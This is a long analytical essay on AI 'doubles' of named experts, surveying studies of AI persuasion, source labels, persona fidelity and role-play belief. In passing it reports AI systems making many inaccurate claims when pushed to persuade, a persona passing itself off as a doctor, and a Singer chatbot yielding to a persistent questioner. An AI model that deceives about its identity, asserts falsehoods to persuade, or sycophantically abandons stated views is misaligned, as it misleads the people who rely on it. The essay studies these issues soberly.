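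The durability of the effects, however, is weak evidence that people did think carefully, since attitudes formed without much thought tend to fade faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had, which one would not expect if it had merely overwhelmed people. The evidence is weak because so little of either effect was left.

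### The cost in accuracy

Instructing a model to use more facts can also make it say more false things. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checks rated 78 per cent of claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate under other prompts, but only 62 per cent when the prompt asked for facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, and that 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the experiments.

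The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers instructed one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. This was a mild test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were also not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

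People did little to filter out inaccurate claims. In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the speaker had lied or made things up.

If people cannot tell true claims from false ones, the speaker's record matters. That would weaken the most reassuring reason for thinking that names don't matter, which is that people can judge an argument for themselves. People who ignore a false title are safer from impostors, but if they also ignore a good reputation, they lose one of the few signs of accuracy they have.

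### Experts nobody has heard of

None of these experiments used a name that participants already admired. The policy messages came from "policy expert" followed by a number, and Frederick Shields does not exist. Someone who has read Gabby Bernstein's books for ten years has a relationship with her that they don't have with a stranger who holds a doctorate. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly acknowledge that, because their persuaders and listeners were strangers, the AI might not be more persuasive than someone the audience knows and trusts.

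Most of the experiments also compared an AI with a human, but users of a Singer chatbot know it is software. To find out what his name adds, researchers would have to compare an anonymous chatbot with the same chatbot speaking as Singer, and tell both groups that an AI wrote every word.

The effect of the stated source may also depend on the kind of message. Gallegos and colleagues note that their texts relied on evidence and logic, which people may find credible from any source. They expect authorship to matter more when an AI writes in a personal, human-sounding way. Self-help doubles often write this way, and readers cannot judge their claims of personal experience without considering who is speaking. Experiments with other labels and kinds of message have found that the stated source changes how people respond.

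### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

People pay for an AI double of a coach because they want to change their behavior, for example by leaving a bad relationship or getting up earlier. The label experiments measured opinions, judgments and intentions, which may be poor guides to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat about something else, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

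The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05. With so few versions, a moderate correlation is still possible, but an experiment on opinions cannot substitute for one on behaviour.

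Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Paying subscribers to Tony Robbins's double probably resemble the supporters, since they already accept much of what he says and want encouragement to act on it. More facts may do little for them, and a familiar voice might do more, but none of these experiments tested that.

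An AI can prompt small actions without a famous name. In the last part of Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human persuaders, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on giving. Participants did not know who was asking for the money, but they knew it would go to Save the Children, and the experiment did not test donations to a charity they had never heard of.

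## When the stated source does change people's response

The studies of policy messages and moral dilemmas found little sign that a speaker's label changes minds, but other experiments have found clear effects. Many of these asked people to rate the speaker or the message rather than measuring whether their beliefs changed. For example, two groups might read the same paragraph saying that people who wake at four often go to bed too early, with one group thinking a sleep specialist wrote it and the other thinking an AI did. The first group may well rate the author as more expert, and may also find the paragraph slightly more convincing. Yet both groups could be equally likely to think that they go to bed too early themselves.

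Labels may therefore affect people's ratings of the speaker more than their belief in what the speaker says. The best tests of this hypothesis are experiments that measured both.

### From the nurse to the advice

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults three short exchanges in which a fictional person asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, or whether to freeze their eggs. Some participants read that the answers came from Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal. Others read that they came from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT.

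The last column below shows how much higher the human nurse scored than the AI nurse, as a share of the whole scale. The last two rows cover only the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort.

| Question | Scale | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT | Human nurse's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How competent is the source? | 1 to 7 | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 | 13% |
| How benevolent is the source? | 1 to 7 | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 | 11% |
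| How credible is the advice? | 1 to 5 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 | 10% |
| Should the person follow it? | 1 to 4 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 | 5% |

The human nurse's lead is largest when people judge the nurse and smallest when they judge what the patient should do. On that last question, the lead was only 0.16 points, while advice that sounded like common sense scored 0.28 points higher than accurate but surprising advice, such as to keep eating full-fat dairy and cut down on carbohydrates. Even this question doesn't measure belief change, because participants were advising a fictional patient and nobody had asked for their opinion beforehand.

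A German experiment on sunscreen found a similar pattern. In February 2024, 1,059 people read an explanation of the nanoparticles in some sunscreens, which ended by recommending their use. Half read that it came from a chatbot called ChatAI, and half that it came from a human scientist. People rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot, at 5.64 out of 7 against 5.11. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that machines seem to have no personal interests. People also rated the information as more credible when it was attributed to the scientist, at 5.38 against 4.96. Whichever source they thought it came from, they found the text more objective when it appeared gradually, as in a live chat. The researchers did not ask whether people would now buy the sunscreen.

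*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, an earlier paper by Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), states the distinction in its title. The same distinction appeared in the laptop dilemma, where readers rated the invented philosopher Frederick Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed advice from both about equally.

People do not always favour the human. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, participants assessing matches at the 2024 Olympics were slightly more confident in their judgments after reading information labelled as an AI's than after reading the same kind of information labelled as an expert's. Sometimes the speaker seems not to affect even ratings. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) had people read AI-written dialogues and guess who was talking. Those who recognised an AI gave an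 average credibility rating of 4.11, compared with 4.18 among those who thought they were reading a conversation between humans. But people who guessed differently may also have differed in other ways.

### Whether a title helps a chatbot

Landrum and colleagues tested an AI nurse, which is close to a credentialed persona. Participants rated this specialist AI no more competent than ChatGPT and its advice no more credible. About 500 people heard from each source, so the experiment would probably have detected a sizeable advantage.

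Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) had tried something similar in three fields in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*. They showed 199 people in the UK a dialogue in which one character gives another a short argument, for instance in favour of an imaginary stomach drug called Celunova. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, but the label credited them to an AI, an AI "explicitly trained" on data from the field, an average UK citizen, or a human professional such as a doctor. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the argument was to persuade the character.

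| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on the field | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

The specialist AI did not do significantly better than the plain one in any field. In health, it did significantly worse than an ordinary citizen, who presumably knows less about stomach drugs than a system trained on medical data. The human professional did not significantly outscore the citizen either. But only about 50 people saw each label, so the margin of error on a difference between two labels is roughly 10 points, and a specialist label could still help in finance or politics.

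These are also predictions about somebody else. Most people probably assume that a doctor's word influences others, and would say so even if it had little influence. The experiment therefore shows what people believe about the effect of labels, and the actual effect may be smaller.

Neither experiment had the AI introduce itself as a doctor, as "Emilie" did. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) comes closer. Participants talked to a chatbot called Drew, which gave them some misinformation. For one group, an expert agent called Dr. Kerry then corrected it. That group rated Dr. Kerry above Drew for expertise (5.59 against 4.72) and trustworthiness (5.29 against 4.79). Kerry's title may have helped, but Kerry had also just corrected Drew's mistake. Drew's ratings were about the same when the correction came from a web page instead, so Kerry's title did not make the correction more damaging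 to Drew.

A medical persona may appeal most to people who avoid real doctors. In a study by Landrum and colleagues, participants who agreed more strongly with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent. The correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13) and came from an exploratory analysis. If the pattern holds up, the people most receptive to a simulated nurse would also be the least likely to check its advice with a real one.

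### True and false labels on financial advice

An AI double imitates an expert's manner as well as using their name, but most label experiments keep the manner constant. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied style and label separately. They wrote advice on eight money problems, such as credit card debt and travel insurance, in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, the measured style of a certified financial planner, and the chatty style of a forum user describing what had worked for them. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same across styles. The 285 American participants saw the advice with the correct label, no label or a false one.

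Without labels, people rated the planner-style text above the assistant-style text on eight of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on it. Correct labels had little effect, but false labels helped the AI. When assistant-style text was labeled as coming from a planner or a forum, people rated its overall quality and its fit to the situation about 0.42 standard deviations higher than when it had no label. The gain was largest with the planner label, though the researchers treat that comparison as descriptive.

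*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), a companion analysis, grouped the ratings differently. Labeling the advice as a planner's made the source seem more knowledgeable, by about 0.23 standard deviations, and the message seem slightly clearer and more relevant. The label did not significantly reduce people's concern that the advice might mislead someone or cost them money. The style of the text affected more of the ratings than the label did.

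This suggests that Hussey's double might keep much of its appeal without his name, provided it still talked like a coach. An operator might also get the authority of a financial planner by writing like one, without the legal trouble of claiming to be one. However, participants were rating advice to a fictional person and didn't have to decide what to do with their own savings.

### A human byline on a bad argument

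A label might also change how well people reason about a message, which ratings of quality or trust would not measure. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 people a short introduction to logical fallacies and then 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that Nepalese people should stick to tradition because fear of snakes had long kept them alive. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no labels, and rated how logical each comment was on a scale from 1 to 5.

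| Label on every comment | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy received similar ratings whatever the label. So people who thought a human had written the comments were worse at telling good arguments from bad. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

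This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond to the argument and ignore the speaker. Readers who saw no label were the best at spotting fallacies, and those who were told that a person wrote the comment did much worse. This is odd, because readers would normally assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment under a news story, so the label should have made little difference. Perhaps the unlabelled group suspected an AI, since the study took place in 2026. A gap of nearly a full point on a five-point scale deserves some caution until someone repeats the experiment.

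Readers who saw "written by AI" did no better than those who saw no label, so the table doesn't support the idea that an AI label makes people more critical. The table also provides no direct evidence about experts. A famous name may make readers even less critical, or it may prompt them to look for the person's known weaknesses.

### Correcting false beliefs

In three experiments, a chatbot tried to argue people out of a mistaken belief. What people thought about the speaker affected how much they revised that belief.

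*Artificial Influence?* recruited 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that widespread fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. In the treated groups, they had up to five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which tried to correct them. Depending on the group, they thought they were talking to an expert on the topic, another survey participant who disagreed with them, or ChatGPT. The conversations reduced certainty in all three groups, and 29 per cent of people switched to the accurate belief. Compared with the supposed fellow participant, the supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more, but the openly labelled ChatGPT did not.

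Those two comparisons alone do not establish that the expert label worked better than the ChatGPT label, because one difference can narrowly reach statistical significance while a similar one narrowly misses it. They do show that a claim of expertise can strengthen an argument that people already resist. Discussing her team's results in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) warns that if people come to trust AI less, anyone who wants to persuade them will have more reason to put a human label on AI-written text.

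*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that presenting the chatbot as human helped even without a claim of expertise in the subject. The researchers recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Claude then argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew they were talking to an AI, while the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A comparison group discussed the fire department.

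Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points out of 100 in the AI group and by 12.9 points in the human group, while it hardly changed in the comparison group. The drops under the two labels differed by 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. The researchers had predicted a larger drop in the AI group because they thought people would find it less embarrassing to be corrected by a machine.

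Their main weakness is that they removed 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those given the human label. The remaining participants may have been unusually easy to convince. Including the 87 would have cut the difference to about 4 points if they had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, and to less than 2 if they had not changed their minds at all. Such doubts are common when researchers put a human label on an AI. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), 50 people were told that a human teaching assistant had written their feedback in a computing exercise, and 23 of them did not believe it.

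The result also conflicts with Boissin's experiment, which used much the same procedure and found that the label made no difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about who is speaking when the subject is their health, and that the public had become warier of chatbots by the time of their study. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

### A warning about the speaker's politics

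The third experiment changed what people thought of the chatbot's motives. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. All participants talked to ChatGPT for three rounds and knew what it was. The researchers told it to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful.

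Before the conversation, one group of participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. A second group read a stronger version that also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed Democrats a photograph of him beside Donald Trump and Republicans one of him beside Nancy Pelosi. A third group read only that AI systems have biases that their developers try to correct, and a fourth read nothing.

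Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who had read nothing and by 0.86 among people who had read the stronger warning. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 28 per cent (plausible range 16 to 40 per cent). The share of people who reversed their view was 34.4 per cent in the first group and 22.1 per cent in the second. The milder partisan warning weakened persuasion almost as much. Both warnings weakened it significantly more than the general remark about bias did, so the suggestion that the chatbot sided with the other party made the difference.

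DiGiuseppe and Robison found no good evidence in the transcripts that people who distrust a speaker stop listening. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more than the others and argued back more. This looks like the critical distance that defenders of named speakers hope for, but here it left more people holding a belief that most economists think is wrong. The warning gave them a reason to look for objections but did not help them judge the answers.

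### When labels reach beliefs

Both experiments in which a partner's supposed humanity or politics mattered also measured how people saw that partner. Ballot and colleagues' participants rated the AI 0.52 standard deviations less neutral than the supposed human, while belief change differed by 0.30, as the hypothesis predicts. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results fit the hypothesis less well. Their stronger warning reduced belief change by about 0.24 standard deviations, nearly as much as it lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness (0.31) and more than it lowered general trust in AI chatbots (0.10).

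The hypothesis therefore tends to hold, but it fails most clearly when people start out disagreeing with the speaker. In all three experiments on false beliefs, the chatbot contradicted something participants had already said they believed. Readers of the policy messages mostly had no firm view. But disagreement cannot be the whole explanation, because Boissin's participants also believed the conspiracy theories they discussed, and the older experiments on human speakers found the opposite pattern.

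Suspicion about motives is a more promising explanation. People who see a partisan warning learn that the chatbot is working for the other side. In the COVID-19 experiment, participants rated the human partners as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and being convinced may have made them rate their partner more favorably. In *Artificial Influence?*, the fellow participant was introduced as someone who disagreed, so the expert may have benefited from looking less like an opponent. In each case, people had some reason to wonder whose side the speaker was on. A label with only "policy expert" or "AI trained on medical data" gives no such reason, and such labels have mostly changed ratings. The fallacy experiment does not fit this explanation, because a human byline gives no information about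 motives.

If the account is right, a well-known name could weaken an argument as easily as strengthen it. A farmer who knows Peter Singer mainly as a critic of eating meat may start arguing as soon as Singer's name is attached to the malaria charity. Matthew Hussey's subscribers have paid to hear from him, but his name might still add little to what they believe, because they probably have no distrust to overcome.

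### A chief executive and an imitation

Almost all the human speakers so far were invented or anonymous. The main exception is Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand's *The Wade Test* (2024), which used a real chief executive. The researchers built an AI from the executive's past communications and asked employees of the firm to tell its answers from the executive's. They were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

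When employees thought that an answer came from the AI, they rated it as less helpful, whether or not they were right. They may have disliked answers from a machine, or they may have found some answers unhelpful and concluded that a machine had written them. To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran a second study in which they showed members of the public real statements by chief executives and AI imitations of them, and assigned the labels themselves. People again rated the answers labelled as AI-generated as less helpful, whoever had written them.

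So the label caused at least part of the penalty. Similarly, *Me vs. the machine?* reports that people rated personal advice from ChatGPT above advice from humans, but by a smaller margin when they knew the source.

This is useful evidence about doubles, since most of them come with a notice that an AI is speaking. Employees who know they are reading a double of their boss will probably find it less helpful than the boss. But Jeremy Allaire's employees at Circle might reasonably ask whether his double is any better than Claude answering as itself from the same documents. *The Wade Test* compared the imitation only with the original, not with a plain assistant, and it measured helpfulness rather than whether anyone changed their mind.

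### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have made that comparison with a real, named person. *Who are you?* (2026) reviews efforts to build AI clones of specific people, but researchers usually test whether a clone resembles its original. Research on the effects of personas has used invented ones. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, for instance, concerns a breast cancer screening chatbot that speaks as a primary care doctor, as a cancer survivor or as neither. Its designers wanted to know whether women would trust and use it.

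A direct test would need a willing expert, such as the sleep specialist, as well as some participants who already follow her work and others who have never heard of her. Everyone would know that an AI was answering. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to a plain assistant, an assistant reporting what the specialist thinks, her double, or an invented sleep doctor. The invented doctor is needed to tell whether the double's effect comes from the specialist's reputation or just from her profession. Because the researchers would not be passing off an AI as a human, they would not have to exclude a third of a group for seeing through the deception.

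The four speakers should first give the same advice in the same words. A second version could follow Kapadia and colleagues by also varying the style, so that some people would get only her manner and others only her name. Some of the advice should be wrong. If her followers accept her double's mistakes more readily than the plain assistant's, they are trusting the name too much. If they accept only its good advice more readily, the name helps them.

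Participants would rate the speaker and, both before and after the conversation, say what they believed about their own sleep. A month later, the researchers would ask again and find out who had changed their bedtime.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 700 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point effect of the name, and nearly 1,600 per group for a 2-point effect. Testing four speakers with both kinds of participant would take eight groups, so even at 700 per group the experiment would need 5,600 people, half of them followers of one specialist. A university would struggle to find those followers, whereas a company that sells doubles already has them and records what they ask and how long they stay. But the company would have little reason to publish the result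 if the plain assistant did just as well.

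## How faithful simulated opinions are and how much weight they deserve

Suppose the sleep specialist's AI double tells a subscriber to go to bed an hour later. Whether her name should make him more likely to do it depends on how likely she is to have said the same, because she earned her reputation with her own advice, not the software's.

It is easy to mistake a simulation's style for fidelity to the person's opinions. A simulated expert could have the real expert's dry humour and favourite phrases and still recommend something she would never recommend. It could also give exactly her advice in dull, impersonal prose.

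### Dennett and the British panellists

In an early test, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) used DigiDan, the imitation of Daniel Dennett, which the researchers built by fine-tuning GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had people try to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Twenty-five experts on his work picked correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than his. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and people without that background did little better than chance.

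Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, reports that a plagiarism checker found only 5 per cent overlap between the model's answers and the comparison texts, which included Dennett's works, so the model was not simply copying. But the experts were asked to spot the author, so their success rate does not show how often the model agreed with Dennett. An expert might have rejected an answer that matched his view but not his prose, or the reverse. Some of the model's answers were quite unlike Dennett.

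In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme Question Time as particular panellists, half of them politicians. A sample of 948 British people rated the imitations as more coherent and relevant than the real answers. They also rated them as more authentic, meaning more likely to come from the person named, though by a smaller margin. Real answers seemed less authentic to them when credited to the wrong panellist, so they were taking the name into account.

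Raters judged about half of the panellists' real answers to differ in content from the AI imitations, and only about a third to be similar. An imitation's similarity to the real answer had little to do with how authentic it seemed. The imitations also did not sound much like people talking on television. They rarely used phrases such as "I think", which the panellists used a lot, and they repeated far more of the question's wording.

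A simulated answer can differ from the person's own and still be faithful to their views. A politician asked about hospital waiting lists might talk about nurses' pay one week and bad management the next, and believe both. Still, the study shows that listeners are poor judges of fidelity. Newer models probably imitate people better than the ones in the study, but that will not help listeners who judge an answer by how it sounds.

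### The chatbot that Peter Singer disagreed with

The Peter Singer chatbot had the opposite problem at first. Sankalpa Ghose built it from a collection of Singer's writings, with Singer's cooperation. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose recounts that Singer read one of its early dialogues and found the answers accurate but the writing less direct than his own. Singer also objected to the word "delves", which he never uses. Ghose rewrote the style instructions.

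In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, the philosopher Matti Häyry describes later interviewing the chatbot about *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that scientists use in research. He asked whether they should stop using the worm if it meets some criteria for sentience. The chatbot first gave the utilitarian answer that the harm to the worms is negligible and the possible benefits are huge. Häyry then argued that, as a precaution, researchers should stop exposing the worms to odours they try to avoid, because nobody can be certain that they feel nothing. The chatbot gradually came to agree.

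Singer did not. He pointed out that flatulence in public is legal, so banning bad smells for roundworms would be odd, and asked how science could progress without trade-offs.

Singer and Häyry both thought the chatbot was otherwise close to Singer, only less confrontational. Ghose chose that manner by instructing it to give "excellent, friendly and efficient replies", a choice he compares to a painter's decision about a portrait. An instruction to be friendly could easily make a model concede to a polite and persistent questioner. If that happened here, a decision about manner also changed the opinion the chatbot gave, so sounding like Singer and agreeing with him are harder to separate than they first seem.

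Häyry raises the possibility that the chatbot was right about the worms. Singer's published work may support more precaution than he is ready to accept, and it is not obvious why his latest opinion should override fifty years of writing. It is reasonable to want a chatbot to work out what Singer's principles imply, and readers can check that reasoning without his endorsement. But the chatbot got his considered judgement on the worms wrong, which matters to readers who defer to him because he has thought about animals for most of his life.

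One disputed answer does not show how often the chatbot misstates Singer's views. Ghose counts more than 80,000 messages exchanged with it, but nobody has published a figure for how many of its replies Singer would endorse.

### Tests on ordinary people

The largest recent test of fidelity simulated people who are not famous. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, politics and other topics. The researchers gave each person's answers to a language model and told it to respond as that person. They then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article, and compared each person's responses with the model's.

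Accuracy here means how close the simulation's answer is to the person's on the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, its accuracy is 0.83. The correlation is a harder test because it measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had simulations that gave higher answers than other simulations.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
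|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is modest, since random answers score 63 per cent and a model given no information about the person scores 73. Using answers from two and a half hours of questionnaires raised accuracy by about one point.

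An earlier study reported much better results for simulations built from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues object that the study's data are not public, and that it is unclear how much the survey questions differed from what people had already said in the interviews.

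An AI double of a well-known expert can draw on far more material than a questionnaire, much of it about the subject people consult her on. The double should therefore do better than these simulations on questions she has answered in print. But a subscriber can look those answers up. He is more likely to need the double for something she never wrote about, such as his odd working hours, and the results of Peng and colleagues are a better guide to how well it will do on such questions.

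In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), a language model impersonated 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had rated their agreement with statements about scientific realism. On average, the simulated views were similar to the real ones. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so this result is only weak evidence that the model simulated any one person accurately.

Simulated philosophers may also be too consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated more strongly than real philosophers' answers do. A simulated utilitarian may therefore hold every view that utilitarians are supposed to hold. Real utilitarians have exceptions and second thoughts, like the weaker principle in Singer's essay on famine, and someone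 who consults a particular philosopher presumably wants those too.

### Twins, mirrors and portraits

Researchers and companies often call these systems "digital twins". Engineers use the term for a computer model of a particular machine, such as a jet engine, that is updated with data from sensors on the machine. An expert's double has no such connection to her. If the specialist changes her mind about afternoon naps, her double will keep recommending them until someone adds new material. McCracken's double of himself was full of information about discontinued gadgets. "Twin" also suggests a complete copy, but the software has only a selection of what the person said, much of it written for an audience.

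Peng and colleagues prefer to call the simulations "funhouse mirrors" because the errors they found ran in consistent directions. The simulations differed from one another less than people do and relied on stereotypes. They also represented some groups better than others, had an ideological slant, and behaved more rationally than people.

"Portrait", Ghose's word for the Singer chatbot, seems even better for a commercial double. People know that a portrait has a painter, who chose the pose and may have had a client to please. A subscriber who read "a portrait of Gabby Bernstein, by Delphi" would at least know that someone besides Bernstein helped make it.

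### Whether playing an expert makes a model more accurate

A credentialed persona has no specific person to be compared with, so the comparable question is whether telling a model that it is a doctor makes its answers correct more often. Many prompt-writing guides have assumed that it does.

The evidence was already mixed in 2024. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested the knowledge of seven models playing 162 roles. Models playing an expert did better in that expert's field than models playing an expert in something else. But across a broad field such as the social sciences, they did no better than models with no role, and they beat those models only in some narrow specialities. The psychologist role scored highest on psychology questions, for example, while the average medical role did much worse than no role on health questions.

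Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) got somewhat better results in *Principled Personas*, which tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details about the expert could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. This matters for commercial personas, which tend to include details such as a home town or a hobby.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles lowered accuracy even without such details. On a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent with no role to 68.0 with a very short expert description and 66.3 with a long one. In one case they asked a small model for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly gave 35/36, since only a double one falls short. In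 the role of a mathematics expert, it wrongly counted nine outcomes with a total below 3. The expert roles did improve the tone and format of many answers. Hu and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that a role pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

Results are better for larger and newer models. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests that assigned the model a role, such as asking a cardiologist for an emergency guideline on heart failure, and gave eight models each request with and without the role. With the role, seven models scored higher for correctness, by up to 9 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.6 points lower. The role usually added expert detail as well. But every model's score for following explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas,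 fell by 17 to 30 points.

Ji and colleagues also warn that roles encourage invented specifics, giving the example of a cardiologist's guideline with a made-up reference. In their averages, the effect is small, under 2.5 points in every model and slightly in the role's favour in two of them. A rule-based program checked whether the models had followed their instructions, but a language model graded everything else against checklists, so "correct" here means that another model graded the answer as correct.

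Together, these experiments give users little reason to trust a chatbot more or less because it calls itself a doctor, though the role fairly reliably makes its answers look more like a doctor's.

### Lines the model does not stand by

A model playing Aristotle will state that the Sun goes round the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined whether the role changes more than the model's words. They use "belief" as shorthand for two measurable things: how a model's internal activity classifies a statement, and whether the model sticks to it later.

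For the internal measure, they trained a truth probe, a simple statistical classifier that separates true statements from false ones by the activity they produce inside the model, and tried it on models playing 15 historical characters. One test statement for Darwin was that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, which is false but which he would have accepted. On a scale where 0 is the model's usual reading for falsehoods and 1 is its usual reading for truths, fine-tuning a large model on a character's answers raised the reading for such false statements by only 0.05. Prompting also changed the readings little. A more intensive kind of character training raised them by 0.12.

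The results were similar in conversation. The researchers had each character assert one of these period beliefs and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned characters defended the belief 14 per cent of the time, and the intensively trained ones 62 per cent. Characters often gave up the belief while staying in role.

The real Darwin would presumably have asked which experts. A lightly built persona may therefore be least faithful when a user argues with it, which is also when a supporter of critical distance would hope to learn the most. Singer's chatbot gave way similarly on the roundworms. The parallel is loose because the experiment used factual errors that the model had plenty of information to contradict, while a moral question has no such settled answer. The probes may also measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as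 true.

When a simulated Darwin endorses the aether, the user learns something about Darwin but nothing about how the model would answer outside the role. The user should therefore not count the answer twice, as the opinion of both a great scientist and a well-informed machine.

### Walton's questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied everyday argument, thought it reasonable to accept a claim because an expert makes it, as long as one is ready to stop accepting it if certain questions get bad answers. He listed six such questions for human experts, and most need rewording for an AI double.

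| Walton's question | Asked about the sleep specialist's double |
|---|---|
| How credible is she as an expert? | She is credible, but how closely does the double follow her? |
| Is she an expert in the relevant field? | Does the material behind the double cover this problem? |
| What did she say that implies the claim? | Is there a lecture or article in which she says it? |
| Is she personally reliable? | What has the operator told the double to do, and who pays the operator? |
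| Do other experts agree? | Do other people agree, and not just other personas? |
| What evidence supports her claim? | Does the evidence exist outside the chatbot? |

The third question weakens the argument most. Walton's form of argument assumes that the expert asserted the claim. If a subscriber asks about something the specialist never discussed, that premise is false, however good the imitation. This leaves the weaker argument that she would probably say this and is usually right, but an answer presented under her name omits the "probably".

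### How far belief should move

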